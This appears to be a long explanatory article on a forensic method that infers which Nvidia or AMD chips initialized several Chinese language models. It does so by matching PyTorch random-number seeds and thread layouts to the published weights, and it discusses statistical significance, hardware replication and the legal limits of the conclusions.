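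Each table a GPU creates moves its streams forward, so the search also has to account for the tables created earlier. If an H100 SXM has already created 5 billion weights, its streams have advanced by roughly 18,500 places. PyTorch advances them in steps of four, so an investigator who knows nothing about the earlier tables must repeat the whole search for about 4,600 possible starting points. A developer's published code, or the code for a related model, can reduce that number by showing the order in which the tables are usually created.

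Some smaller details are also uncertain. The developer may have drawn the starting values from an even distribution or cut off the tails of the bell curve. The published files may store a table with its rows and columns swapped, or combine two tables that the software created separately. A wrong guess about any of these usually leaves no match at all.

If the split and the earlier draws are both unknown, a single preserved row is no longer enough to identify the chip. The row can reveal that it contains, say, draw 135 of certain streams, but many thread counts could produce that with a suitable split and a suitable number of earlier draws. A second row from the same part solves the problem. Suppose that one row begins at position i1 with draw q1 of stream t1, and the other begins at position i2 with draw q2 of stream t2. The position rule then gives

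T = ((i2 − i1) − (t2 − t1)) / (q2 − q1).

This formula uses only differences, so it doesn't matter where the part began or how many draws came before it. For example, rows 100 and 10,000 of a 4,096-column table from a B200 are 40,550,400 positions apart. Row 100 begins with draw 1 of stream 106,496, and row 10,000 begins with draw 135 of stream 40,960. The formula gives (40,550,400 + 65,536) / 134 = 303,104, which is the thread count of a B200. If the streams had already advanced by 5,000 places, the draws would be 5,001 and 5,135, and the answer would be the same. Each additional row from the same part provides another check, so even Kimi K3's 13 rows could determine the thread count several times over.

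### Why DePue tests the winner on other weights

The best of 6 trillion candidates will look impressive even if all of them are wrong, because it is the one whose values happen to resemble the published weights most closely. An investigator can unintentionally make a false match more likely by trying different splits, selections of rows or distributions until one seems to work.

The held-out test removes this problem because DePue has only one candidate left, and nothing to adjust, when he checks it against the weights he set aside. If the candidate won by luck, its correlation on those weights should be close to zero, but if it has the right seed and layout, the correlation should be about as high as before on weights of the same kind.

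The test is most demanding if the new weights come from a different table, because the right combination then also has to predict how far the earlier tables had advanced the streams. Searching for the best starting point instead would turn the test into a second search, which could also find a match by chance.

### How sigma measures a match

A correlation of 0.1 could easily arise by chance with 20 weights, but almost certainly not with 20 million. To compare correlations from different numbers of weights, DePue converts them to sigma, the number of standard deviations by which a match exceeds the average for unrelated numbers.

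The conversion is simple. When two sets of N numbers are unrelated, the products x × y are positive about as often as negative and mostly cancel out. The sum of N such products typically grows only as √N, while a real relationship makes it grow in proportion to N. Dividing by N to get a correlation, one finds that chance correlations have a standard deviation of 1/√N. So

sigma ≈ r × √N.

With a correlation of 0.005 and 100 million weights, sigma is 0.005 × 10,000 = 50. The table gives some other combinations.

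| Weights compared | Number | Correlation | Sigma |
|---|---|---|---|
| One preserved row with 4,096 columns | 4,096 | 1 | 64 |
| 13 such rows | 53,248 | 1 | 231 |
| One trained table, 4,096 by 2,048 | 8.4 million | 0.005 | 14 |
| Twelve such tables | 101 million | 0.005 | 50 |
| A larger set with a fainter trace | 2.5 billion | 0.001 | 50 |

The formula treats the candidate's values as independent random numbers, and the output of Philox is close enough to that for this purpose. The trained weights don't need to be independent of one another, and training does produce patterns in them. A wrong candidate's values are unrelated to those patterns, so they correlate with the published weights to about the same small extent whatever those weights look like.

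Unemployment Labs reports that the strongest evidence for each of the six Blackwell models ranges from 49 sigma to 1,385 sigma across the models. The weakest individual test in the report gives 20 sigma. The 1,385 figure probably comes from the 469 selected rows of V4-Flash. If the model's embedding table has 4,096 columns, those rows contain 1,921,024 numbers, and a perfect match would give 1,386 sigma. An average correlation of 0.999 would lower that to about 1,385.

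Different kinds of trace can produce the same sigma. A match of 49 sigma could come from 2,401 perfectly preserved numbers or from 96 million weights with a correlation of 0.005, and both would be equally unlikely to arise by chance. But an exact match is easier to check by eye and allows finer tests of the hardware.

### The best match that chance would produce

Unrelated numbers reach 5 sigma only about once in 3.5 million comparisons, so a 5 sigma match would be strong evidence if DePue had made a single comparison. A search of 6 trillion comparisons would produce more than a million such matches by chance. DePue therefore has to compare his results with the best match expected by chance in the whole search.

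That level is roughly the sigma that a single unrelated candidate has a 1 in 6 trillion chance of exceeding. On a bell curve, this is about 7.3, or 7.4 if strong negative correlations also count. A common shortcut for M tries is √(2 ln M). For 6 trillion tries, it gives √(2 × 29.42), or about 7.7, which is slightly too high.

Unemployment Labs says the strongest chance match would reach about 8 sigma. This is a cautious round number, because the probability that any of 6 trillion unrelated candidates would reach 8 sigma is about 0.4%.

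All the results in the report are far above this level, and the weakest is 20 sigma. Even if DePue had tried a thousand times as many combinations as he reported, the level would rise only from 7.7 to 8.5 by the shortcut. One would need about 10^87 tries to expect a chance match of 20 sigma, which no computer could carry out, so luck in the search is not a serious explanation for any of the six matches.

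The comparison is even more favorable for the held-out tests because DePue fixed the combination beforehand. Each test is therefore a single try, and the ordinary threshold of about 5 sigma would be enough.

### The peaks at 132, 148 and 152 SMs

A chart in the report, which Jones reproduces, compares the correlations for different SM counts in three models. The correlation peaks at 132 for DeepSeek-V3, the count for Hopper, at 148 for V4-Flash, the count for the B200 and B300, and at 152 for Kimi K3, the count for the GB200 and GB300.

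For each model, the position rule predicts that the correlation will peak sharply at the true SM count and nearly vanish at neighboring counts. Suppose that a chip with 148 SMs created a table of 100 million weights and an investigator tests the right seed with 147 SMs. The two layouts agree only in the first 301,056 positions, about 0.3% of the table. If the true layout gives a correlation of 0.005 and 50 sigma, those positions contribute only about 0.15 sigma, too little to distinguish from random variation. In preserved rows further down the table, the wrong count gives no agreement.

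The peaks fall at the SM counts of chips that Nvidia sells, which is itself evidence that the matches are real. If a flaw in the analysis were creating false matches, there is no obvious reason they would fall at those counts. They might fall at 119 for one model and 163 for another, or at the same number every time. This argument is strongest if DePue tested every count over a wide range, because if he tested only the counts of known chips, a match could not have fallen anywhere else.

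A general property of trained weights would also struggle to explain these results, because the models peak at different counts. All three are large language models from Chinese companies, and V3 and V4-Flash come from the same developer. The peak at 132 for V3 also matches the H800, the chip DeepSeek had disclosed using for that model.

### What a high sigma cannot rule out

Sigma measures how well one seed and one layout fit the weights. A very high value makes it almost certain that some process put the starting values in that arrangement, but it doesn't show what kind of machine ran the process. DePue relies on two further facts to identify the chip. PyTorch uses 2,048 threads per SM on these chips, and Nvidia's Blackwell models are the only plausible chips with 148 or 152 active SMs. If either were wrong, the conclusion about the chip would be false even with a match at 1,385 sigma.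 Comparing more weights would raise the sigma but wouldn't make that conclusion more certain.

Emergent overstates the case when it describes the fingerprints as "consistent only with" initialization on Blackwell. Unemployment Labs itself names an exception, a specially configured AMD chip that produces the same layouts. More generally, the search works by calculating what a B200 or GB200 would have written, and any computer can do that calculation. A developer could in principle create a Blackwell layout without a Blackwell chip, either to mislead investigators or because someone had written a fixed thread count into the company's software.

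Neither of these seems likely. A developer would gain nothing obvious from making its model appear to come from restricted hardware, and an engineer who fixed the thread count would have little reason to choose exactly 303,104 or 311,296. But these are judgments about how companies behave, and the sigma values don't make them more certain.

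## Confirm the match on a physical chip and rule out AMD

For two of the six models, DePue checked the calculated layouts by running the initialization on actual Nvidia chips and comparing the output with the published weights. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the match was exact enough to rule out an AMD chip that can produce the same layout.

### The B300 and the H100

DePue ran standard PyTorch on a B300 and compared its output with the 469 rows he had selected from V4-Flash. According to Antipov, 445 rows matched the output bit for bit, another 16 had a correlation with it above 0.99, and the remaining eight fell below that.

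The rows are probably 4,096 numbers long, which fits the 1,385 sigma result. At that length, the 445 identical rows contain 1,822,720 values. The eight weakest rows must also be fairly close to their starting values, because the total would be below 1,385 sigma if their average correlation were below about 0.93.

DePue repeated the run on an H100 and could not reproduce the rows. This run is a control, because if the comparison mistakenly counted any output as a match, the H100's output would have matched too. The position rule predicts this failure. Two unrelated starting values rounded to BF16 agree exactly about once in a thousand times, so an H100 should match about four of the 4,096 numbers in each row.

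Someone with access to both chips could repeat the test as follows:

1. Download the embedding table from DeepSeek's own files and select the preserved rows.
2. On a B200 or B300, install a version of PyTorch that uses the position rule, and check that it reports 148 SMs.
3. Set the recovered seed and move the streams forward to where they were when DeepSeek created the table.
4. Create a table of the same size, with the same split between GPUs and the same standard deviation.
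5. Round the output to BF16 and compare it with the published rows, number by number.
6. Do the same on an H100 without changing the seed or the software.

The check needs little computation. V4-Flash has a vocabulary of 129,280 tokens, according to Atomic Chat's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731-GGUF*, a page of compressed versions of the model. With 4,096 columns, its embedding table has about 530 million values and fits easily on one GPU. DePue's repository supplies rows and scripts, but Jones points out that releasing code is not independent replication. Selecting the rows again from DeepSeek's files, instead of using DePue's, would make the check more independent.

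### What a physical run adds

In the search, DePue had to supply the thread count himself. On a physical chip, PyTorch reads the number of SMs from the hardware and calculates the thread count from it. The B300 run therefore tests whether a B300 has 148 SMs, whether PyTorch gives each one 2,048 threads, and whether the position rule correctly describes where the threads write. An error in any of these assumptions would have prevented the match.

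The run also tests the chip's arithmetic. A simulation on an ordinary processor can put every value in the right place and still get some of the last digits wrong, because processors approximate functions such as sine differently. These errors are far too small to affect a correlation, but comparing individual bits reveals them.

Different GPUs often produce results that differ in the last digits. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes how the same language model, with the same prompt and software, gives different outputs on different GPUs. Running a model involves sums of thousands of numbers, and the rounding errors depend on the order in which a chip adds them. Initialization doesn't involve such sums. Each starting value comes from a short, fixed series of operations, so two chips that perform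 those operations identically will produce exactly the same bits.

This makes it less likely that DeepSeek generated the rows on a CPU that imitated a Blackwell layout. A CPU uses its own approximations, so it would probably have produced slightly different numbers in many of the 445 rows. The test is less informative about a Hopper chip with an altered thread count, because the ordinary H100 failed on its layout and its arithmetic may be identical to the B300's. Running an H100 with 303,104 threads would be a useful further control. If it reproduced the 445 rows, the exact match would show that an Nvidia GPU had created them, but only the thread count would point to Blackwell. If it failed, the last bits of the numbers would also be evidence of Blackwell.

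### Why the test cannot separate a B300 from a B200

The B200 and B300 share a layout and belong to the same generation, and they should calculate logarithms, sines and cosines in the same way. The B300's main advantages are more memory and faster arithmetic at very low precision, neither of which affects the starting values. A B200 should therefore reproduce the same 445 rows. DePue's use of a B300 for his test is no reason to think DeepSeek used one too.

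DePue also rented a GB200 and reproduced all 13 of Kimi K3's preserved rows with the recovered seed, but a GB300 has the same 152 SMs and should give the same result. Antipov and Jones both say that the V4-Flash rows matched bit for bit, but neither says this about the K3 rows. The K3 run confirms that a real GB200 produces the layout found in the weights, but it may be a less strict test of the chip's arithmetic.

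### How an AMD chip could produce the same layout

AMD's MI300X is a data center GPU that competes with Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips. Its processing units are called compute units, and PyTorch treats them like SMs when it calculates the number of threads. Owen reports that DePue set up an MI300X to use 148 or 152 of its compute units and confirmed that it reproduced the two Blackwell layouts.

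A complete MI300X has 304 compute units, 38 on each of eight smaller dies, so in normal use its layout differs from a GB200's. But AMD's management software includes a dual-GPU mode, which makes the two halves of a card appear to other software as separate GPUs. In this mode, each half of an MI300X would have 152 compute units, the same as the number of SMs in a GB200, and so the same thread count.

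| Part of an MI300X in use | Compute units | Threads | Nvidia chips with the same layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole chip | 304 | 622,592 | None in the study |
| Half | 152 | 311,296 | GB200, GB300 |
| Half, with four units disabled | 148 | 303,104 | B200, B300 |
| Quarter | 76 | 155,648 | None in the study |

The chip can't be divided equally into parts of 148 units. Getting that number would require disabling four units in each half, or 156 units on the whole chip, which would waste computing power for no obvious benefit. The AMD explanation is therefore more plausible for the 152-unit layout than for the 148-unit one.

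### The 377 values that separate the vendors

DePue distinguished Nvidia chips from AMD chips by small differences in how they perform one calculation. He found 377 values for which Nvidia's result differed from AMD's and compared both with the published weights of V4-Flash. The weights matched Nvidia's result in 363 cases and AMD's in none.

Owen does not name the calculation, but there are few candidates. Philox uses only whole numbers, so both vendors' chips produce the same raw random numbers. The usual standard for computer arithmetic also fixes the results of multiplication, addition and square roots to the last bit. It allows more variation in logarithms, sines and cosines, all of which the Box-Muller transform uses. PyTorch generates these values with Nvidia's cuRAND library on Nvidia chips, as Emergent notes, and with AMD's equivalent on AMD chips. cuRAND calculates the sine and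 cosine with a fast, approximate function built into the GPU, so they are the most likely source of the difference.

The number of differing values also fits this explanation. PyTorch calculates starting values in a 32-bit format, which has 65,536 steps for every step in BF16. If two chips' results differ by one 32-bit step, rounding to BF16 removes the difference except about once in 65,536 times, when the results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. If DePue compared all 1,921,024 values in the 469 rows, the two vendors' results differed in about one of every 5,100. That implies an average difference of about 13 32-bit steps, or roughly one part in a million. Two careful calculations of a sine would normally agree to within a step or two, but fast approximations could easily differ by 13.

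The remaining 14 values match neither vendor, and Owen doesn't explain them. In the hardware test, every number in the 445 identical rows matches the B300, so if the 377 values come from the 469 rows, the 14 must be in the other 24, which training probably changed slightly. If the 377 values are spread evenly, about 19 of them would be in those 24 rows, so it would not be surprising if training had altered 14.

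Even without this test, the 445 identical rows are strong evidence against AMD. With 377 differences spread over 469 rows, more than half the rows should contain at least one. If an MI300X had created the table, the B300 would have reproduced only about 200 of the 445 rows exactly. DePue therefore has good grounds to rule out AMD for V4-Flash.

### Why the other five models remain open

Owen says the test could not settle the question for the other five models, but does not give the reasons. The test requires rows that are still identical to their starting values and are stored precisely enough to show a difference of one part in a million if it crosses a rounding boundary.

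The faint traces in heavily trained weights can't distinguish Nvidia's chips from AMD's, because both would produce almost exactly the same correlation with those weights. If Nvidia's values matched such weights at 50 sigma, the evidence for Nvidia over AMD would be only about 0.00005 sigma. No model has enough weights to make up the difference.

A shortage of rows doesn't fully explain the result for Kimi K3. If its 13 rows are also 4,096 numbers long, they contain 53,248 values. At the rate in V4-Flash, about ten of these should differ between the vendors, which would be enough to tell Nvidia from AMD if the rows still held their exact starting values. The rows have therefore probably changed a little, or Moonshot drew the starting values from a distribution for which the two vendors' calculations agree, such as a uniform distribution, which requires no logarithms, sines or cosines.

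Weight decay is one way the rows could have changed. An investigator can estimate the total shrinkage, but the software also rounds the weights after each of perhaps 100,000 training steps. In 32-bit arithmetic, those rounding errors would typically add up to about 90 times the gap between adjacent numbers, while Nvidia's and AMD's results differ by only roughly 13 gaps. The rows would still correlate almost perfectly with their starting values, and a GB200 could still confirm their layout, but their last digits would no longer identify the chip's manufacturer.

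### How likely AMD is for those models

Unemployment Labs considers AMD very unlikely for the other five models. Owen's reason is that a company would have had to configure an entire cluster in an unusual way. This is a strong argument against AMD in the case of MiniMax-M3, the only one of the five with the 148-unit layout. It is weaker for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K3, Kimi K3.1-Pro and Ling-3.1-flash, which have the 152-unit layout, because a company could get that layout by dividing each MI300X in half.

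Still, a company training a large model would have little reason to split each MI300X card in two. The training software already has to divide the model among many GPUs, and splitting the cards would double the number of GPUs it had to coordinate while halving the memory of each. Splitting a card makes more sense for running several small models at once. If Chinese companies were training large models on MI300X chips, some would probably also use the chips whole, which would produce a 304-unit layout. None of the eleven models in DePue's main comparison has that layout.

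Developers do train models on these chips. AMD's *Introducing Instella-MoE* describes a language model the company trained from scratch on MI300X and MI325X GPUs. Like V4-Flash, the model uses routed experts, but it has 16 billion weights compared with V4-Flash's 284 billion. AMD also had an interest in using its own hardware.

The best evidence against AMD for V4-Pro comes from its sister model, V4-Flash, which DeepSeek released on the same day. V4-Flash's exact match shows that DeepSeek had access to Nvidia chips with the B200 or B300 layout. It is simpler to suppose that DeepSeek used another Blackwell system for V4-Pro than a cluster of divided AMD chips.

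The software available for V4-Pro is also weak evidence against AMD. The chip research newsletter SemiAnalysis found that on release day, the model's original files were unusable on AMD's newer MI355X, while two popular programs for running models supported them on Nvidia hardware. If DeepSeek had developed the model on AMD chips, one might expect better AMD support from the start. But the test involved a different AMD chip and software from outside DeepSeek, so it provides little evidence about the company's own systems. AMD similarly explains in a guide to training V4-Flash on the MI355X that the model's design breaks assumptions in the standard training software, but DeepSeek could have solved those problems privately.

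Some of the evidence against AMD for Kimi K3 comes from Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.7-Code, part of which matches the B200 or B300. If both models' fingerprints came from MI300X chips, Moonshot would have had to configure the chips to use 148 units for one model and 152 for the other. Two kinds of Blackwell system explain the same pattern without special configuration. The argument also applies to K3.1-Pro because that model starts from the same seed as K3.

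AMD is hardest to rule out for Ling-3.1-flash. The model has the 152-unit layout, DePue did not test it on a physical chip, and no other Ant Group model in his main comparison has a Blackwell fingerprint. Blackwell is still much more likely, because Ant Group would have had to divide its AMD chips for no clear benefit. Unemployment Labs notes that the US also restricts exports of the AMD hardware to China, so Ant Group would have had access to restricted American chips either way.

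## Test the method on models whose hardware is known

DePue also compared his results with the hardware that developers had publicly named for 24 models. Unemployment Labs reports that the results matched in every case.

### What the 24 cases test

Developers usually name the chips they trained a model on, but the fingerprint comes from initialization. The fingerprint matches the named chip only if DePue recovered the right SM count and the developer initialized the model on that kind of chip. If developers often initialized models on older machines or with software that used a fixed thread count, some of the 24 comparisons should have failed.

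The hardware is clearly known for four models in the report. The developers of DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5 disclosed that they used the H800, and Nvidia said it used the GB200 for its own Nemotron 3 Ultra. Meituan's LongCat-2.0 could be a fifth if DePue counts a missing fingerprint as agreement with Meituan's statement that it used other chips.

Nemotron 3 Ultra is the only Blackwell model among these. Neither the report's main findings nor Antipov's account of the check divides the 24 models by chip generation, although Hopper and Blackwell models test different things. The method never mistook a Hopper model for a Blackwell one, the error that would most damage DePue's conclusion. But someone who answered "Hopper" every time without looking at the weights would also have been right about all the Hopper models. Only known Blackwell models can show that a company's real training system,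 with its custom software, leaves a layout of 148 or 152 SMs when it runs on Blackwell.

### How much a perfect record proves

If the method gives a wrong answer with probability p, independently for each model, the probability of 24 right answers is (1 − p)^24. With an error rate of 5%, this is 29%, so a perfect record would not be surprising. The probability falls to 5% at an error rate of 11.7%, so the record is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any error rate up to about 12%.

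For n independent cases without an error, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n):

| Independent cases, all correct | Highest compatible error rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 24 | 12% |

The 24 cases are probably not all independent. Moonshot made Kimi K2.5 by continuing to train Kimi K2, so the two models should share the same starting values and count as one test. If the 24 models came from only 12 initializations, the limit would be 22%. If Nemotron 3 Ultra were the only Blackwell model, the record would provide almost no evidence about how often the method gets Blackwell models wrong.

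These limits don't reflect the other reasons to trust the method, such as the position rule, the high sigma values and the run on a physical B300. The models with known hardware are more useful for revealing a problem that nobody had thought of. If a quirk of training software made one result in four wrong, the chance of getting all 24 right would be only 0.1%. But a quirk that affected one result in a hundred would go unnoticed 79% of the time.

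DePue could have looked up the disclosed hardware before he examined a model. That might have affected how long he kept trying different splits and table orders, but it was very unlikely to produce a false match. Knowing that a company used H800s does not help anyone find a seed that fits at 132 SMs if none exists. A more realistic concern is that he may have counted only models in which he found a fingerprint. If so, the perfect record would show that his answers are reliable when he finds a fingerprint, but not how often he fails to find one.

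### Nemotron 3 Ultra

Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Ultra, a model with 550 billion weights, on 20 trillion tokens and then published it. DePue found a layout of 152 SMs, the same as in Kimi K3. According to Nvidia's technical report, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the company used the GB200 in a phase at the end of the main training, when it taught the model to handle much longer texts.

The disclosure therefore concerns the opposite end of the process from the fingerprint. The two agree if Nvidia used the same type of system throughout, which is plausible since it makes the chips. A statement about the machine that created the starting values would be a stricter test. The case also supports the method only for the 152-SM layout. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiniMax-M3 have the 148-SM layout, for which the best evidence from a known chip is still the B300 run.

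Nvidia's training settings can be used to estimate what kind of trace survived. The learning rate rose to 0.00025, stayed there until 15 trillion tokens, and then fell to a hundredth of that value. If each training step covered 25 million tokens and weight decay had a strength of 0.1, the model would have gone through 800,000 steps, with learning rates adding up to about 166. Decay would then have left e^−16.6 of each starting value, or about one part in 16 million. Even all 550 billion weights together would give a match of less than 0.1 sigma, so these remnants would be too faint to detect.

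Preserved rows could still give a clear result. Decay would shrink their numbers to around a billionth, but BF16 stores very small numbers with the same relative precision as larger ones, and the correlation doesn't depend on scale. Nvidia did most of the training calculations in a 4-bit format but kept the embedding layers at higher precision. It also averaged versions of the model saved at different points in training. In a preserved row, these versions differ only by a shrinking factor, so their average is still proportional to the starting values.

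This model is unusually convenient for an outside test. Nvidia released a BF16 version from before the later stages of training, in which developers often start using spare tokens. It also released training data and the training recipe. An investigator can check which tokens are missing from the data instead of inferring this from the weights, and may be able to work out the order in which the software created the tables. The tables should have 8,192 columns, the model's internal width. If one GPU created the whole embedding table, each pass through the streams filled 38 rows on a GB200, compared with 37 on a B200 and 33 on an H100 SXM.

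### DeepSeek-V3 and the H800

DeepSeek-V3 is the most relevant of the known Hopper cases because DeepSeek also made the disputed models, V4-Flash and V4-Pro. If the Blackwell layouts came from a habit of DeepSeek's engineers, such as using a fixed thread count in their software, one might expect to see them in V3 too. But the engineers could have changed their software in the 16 months between the releases, so V3 doesn't completely rule out this explanation.

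The case is less impressive as a prediction because most people would have guessed Hopper from the date alone. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, when few companies had Blackwell chips.

The match also cannot confirm that the chips were H800s rather than H100 SXMs, because the weights would look the same either way. A company that had used H100 SXMs would have had a reason to name the H800 instead, since the export rules that led Nvidia to make the H800 did not allow sales of the H100 in China. The same limit applies to Moonshot's disclosures for Kimi K2 and K2.5.

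### LongCat-2.0

DePue found no Nvidia fingerprint in LongCat-2.0, which Meituan says it trained entirely on "AI ASIC superpods", large systems built from chips designed specifically for AI.

A strong match at 132, 148 or 152 SMs would have contradicted Meituan's statement or shown that DePue's procedure finds Nvidia layouts where there are none. The absence of a match is expected if both the statement and the procedure are right, but it does little to confirm the statement, because CPU initialization or unfamiliar software would also explain it.

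### Two layouts in Kimi K2.7-Code

Most of Kimi K2.7-Code's weights are older and match Hopper, but a small part matches the B200 or B300. Moonshot may have added this part to the older model, for example as a module that speeds up answers by predicting several tokens ahead. A new module needs starting values, which engineers generate on whatever machine they are using when they add it.

The model is a known case only if Moonshot says where the new part came from. It is still a useful check, because many possible errors would affect the whole model. If a Blackwell reading came from the file format, the way Moonshot prepares its models for publication, or some general property of recent Chinese models, there would be no obvious reason for it to appear in only one part. A new part made on a newer machine would easily explain the difference. Even a small part has enough values to identify a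 chip. A single table with 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns has about a million values, more than three times the thread count of a GB200.

K2.7-Code also shows why an investigator should examine more than one table. Someone who looked only at the older weights would classify the model as Hopper and miss the evidence of newer chips.

### The shared seed of Kimi K3 and K3.1-Pro

If Kimi K3.1-Pro is K3 with further training, as DePue suspects, their shared seed and layout show that the fingerprint survived the additional training.

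A shared seed doesn't prove that one model came from the other. Engineers often leave the seed at a default value, so Moonshot could have initialized the two models separately with the same one. An outsider can check by directly comparing the models' heavily trained weights. Most of those weights should still be very similar if Moonshot continued training K3, but much further apart if it trained two models separately from the same starting values.

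### Hopper in other companies' models

The newest readable models from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all match Hopper, even though these companies make the same general kind of large language model as the four companies with Blackwell fingerprints. If the method mistook a common feature of recent Chinese models for a Blackwell layout, models from at least a few of these five companies should have matched Blackwell too.

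This counts for more when the models are newer. A Hopper reading for a model from early 2025 would be unremarkable, but one for a model from the autumn of 2026 would be a good control. A company may also have a more recent model whose weights are unpublished or have no recoverable fingerprint.

Two models from the companies that switched are better controls because their release dates are known. MiniMax's M2.7 matches Hopper, although it came out in April 2026, the same month as DeepSeek's V4 models. Ant Group's Ling-3.0-flash also matches Hopper, although it came out in August, four months after V4-Flash and only two months before Ling-3.1-flash. A cause tied only to the date, such as a new PyTorch version that everyone adopted in the spring, would not easily produce this pattern.

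### Rerunning the comparisons

DePue's GitHub repository, macrogrants/checkpoint-forensics, has rows and scripts for five models. One of them, DeepSeek-V3, is not among the six Blackwell models, so the repository covers at most four of those six.

A reader doesn't need to repeat the search of 6 trillion combinations. Finding the right seed is hard, but checking it is easy. The 469 selected rows of V4-Flash probably contain about 1.9 million numbers, which an ordinary laptop can compute in well under a minute. A reasonable way to use the repository would be as follows:

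1. Run the scripts on the rows that DePue supplies and see whether they give the correlations he reports.
2. Change the SM count, for example from 148 to 147 and then to 132. The correlation should nearly vanish, except in rows close to the start of a table.
3. Restore the SM count and change the seed. The correlation should now vanish everywhere.
4. Download the model from the developer's own page and extract the same rows, to make sure that the supplied ones are genuine.
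5. Write a separate program from PyTorch's source code and compare its output with that of DePue's scripts.

Running the scripts unchanged would mainly reveal mistakes in the reported numbers. An error in DePue's version of the position rule could affect every run of his code, so the separate program is a stronger check. None of these steps tests whether the developer used an Nvidia chip, because a laptop can compute the same layout.

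Even if DePue selected the rows because they matched, that could not explain the results for V4-Flash. If none of the model's 129,280 rows had any connection with the candidate seed, the highest correlation would typically be only about 0.07. In the B300 test, 461 of the selected rows had correlations above 0.99.

Jones wrote on 14 November 2026 that his publication, Brave New Coin, had not reproduced the hardware tests. Two days later, Antipov reported that nobody had independently confirmed all the findings. Neither Jones nor Owen disputes that the numbers match. Their reservations concern the AMD alternative and what one can conclude about training, location and the law.

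A blind test would address the shortage of known Blackwell cases, the biggest gap in the record. Someone else could initialize models on a variety of rented chips, train them for a while, and give DePue the weights without saying which chip created which model. Ten correct answers on Blackwell models would lower the highest error rate compatible with the results for that generation to 26%, and 59 would lower it to below 5%. The models could be small, as long as their tables had more values than the chips have threads, so the test would cost very little compared with training a commercial model.

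## Judge what a match says about training, location and the law

Even if every match in DePue's report is correct, the matches do not prove that DeepSeek or Moonshot did anything illegal. That conclusion requires four claims: Blackwell chips created the starting values, Blackwell chips trained the model, the chips were in China, and someone violated export law. Unemployment Labs asserts only the first. It writes that the match "supports, without proving" the second, and that the findings do not establish where the chips were, how the companies got access to them, or whether anyone violated export controls.

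The first claim is close to certain for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, because a physical B300 reproduced 445 of the model's rows exactly. It is very likely for the other five models, but for them it also depends on nobody having set up AMD chips in an unusual way.

Several news stories skipped to the second claim. The headline of Barmann's *Leading Chinese AI Models Were Trained on Nvidia Chips* (2026) presents the training as fact, although the article quotes the words "without proving". Barmann also writes that the companies began training on Nvidia's GPUs only between April and October 2026. Those are release dates, so training must have started earlier, and the companies' older Hopper chips are also Nvidia GPUs. Tom's Hardware describes the report as strong evidence that the developers used Blackwell for training, a claim that is easier to defend. The headline of Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell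 Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) could suggest that someone had located the chips themselves.

DePue's own wording encouraged this. In his list of main findings, he says the six models "read as Blackwell-trained" and dates when Chinese labs "started training on Blackwell." A journalist working from that list could easily have missed the distinction he draws in the summary.

### From initialization to training

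Developers normally initialize a large model on the machines that will train it, because that is the least work. When the training program starts, each GPU in the cluster creates its share of the weights before training begins. Moving this step to another machine would save little time, since one GPU generating 100 billion values per second could create all 284 billion of V4-Flash's weights in about three seconds. The developer would also have to save the weights, copy them and load them again in the right arrangement, usually for no benefit.

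The 24 models with known hardware are some evidence that developers initialize and train a model on the same generation of chip. But a company with only one generation has no choice, so the informative cases would be companies that had both Hopper and Blackwell when they started a model. There may be few of those among the 24.

A developer could also easily create the starting weights on one kind of chip and train the model on another. In a 16-bit format, V4-Flash's weights take up 568 gigabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits per second can copy in under eight minutes. Engineers might test their training code on a small Blackwell system, save the starting weights, and then do the long run on a larger Hopper cluster. They might also start training on Blackwell and move when a rental contract ended or another team needed the chips. Owen mentions that a single run could also use a mix of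 chips. In that case the fingerprint would identify only the chips that created the tables DePue matched.

The fingerprint by itself requires very little hardware. A server with eight B200s has about 1,400 gigabytes of GPU memory, more than twice what V4-Flash's starting weights need. So the match shows that DeepSeek had access to about one Blackwell server for a few seconds. The idea that it had a thousand or more of these chips depends on the inference that it also trained on them.

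The most plausible explanation is still that the companies used Blackwell for at least a large part of each training run. A B200 does training calculations more than twice as fast as an H800, so a company with many B200s would have strong reason to train on them. One company might well have initialized a model on a new test system and trained it on older chips, but the pattern appears at four companies, and it is less likely that all four did this within about six months.

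No equivalent of the physical B300 test could settle the question. Anyone can repeat an initialization from a seed. But to repeat the training, an outsider would need the company's data in the original order, its private software and weeks on a large cluster. Even then, small rounding differences would probably make the result diverge.

### DeepSeek and Huawei

DeepSeek said it trained V3 on H800s, but DePue's table lists no such disclosure for either V4 model. The press has reported that DeepSeek trains on Huawei's Ascend chips.

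If DeepSeek had created and trained V4-Flash entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips, the model would not contain hundreds of rows identical to a B300's output. But DeepSeek could have started the run on Blackwell and done some of the later training on Ascend, or it could use Ascend only to run the finished model for customers. Chipmakers usually mean the latter when they announce that their hardware supports a model, so such an announcement from Huawei would not conflict with DePue's result.

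### Why a missing fingerprint proves little

A model with a Hopper fingerprint could still have been trained mostly on Blackwell. Its developer could have moved it to new machines after initialization or started from older weights, as Moonshot did with most of Kimi K2.7-Code. The Hopper matches for Alibaba, Tencent and others therefore don't show that these companies lack Blackwell chips.

If DePue finds no fingerprint, we can conclude even less, because CPU initialization, private code or an unguessable seed would each hide one. Until November 2026, a developer would probably have used these only by accident or for convenience. Now that the method is public, a company that wants to hide which chips it used can deliberately use any of them with almost no effort, so a missing fingerprint in a later model will be even weaker evidence.

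### How many chips the training would have needed

DePue also estimates how many Blackwell GPUs each training run used. These estimates assume the developer trained the model on the same kind of chip that initialized it, so they aren't evidence that it did.

The method is to estimate the total amount of calculation and divide it by what one chip can do. For each token in the training text, every weight that the model uses takes part in about six operations: two to make the prediction and four to work out the gradients. V4-Flash uses about 13 billion of its 284 billion weights for each token, because it sends each token to only a few of its experts. With 32 trillion tokens, the total is

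6 × 13 billion × 32 trillion ≈ 2.5 × 10^24 operations.

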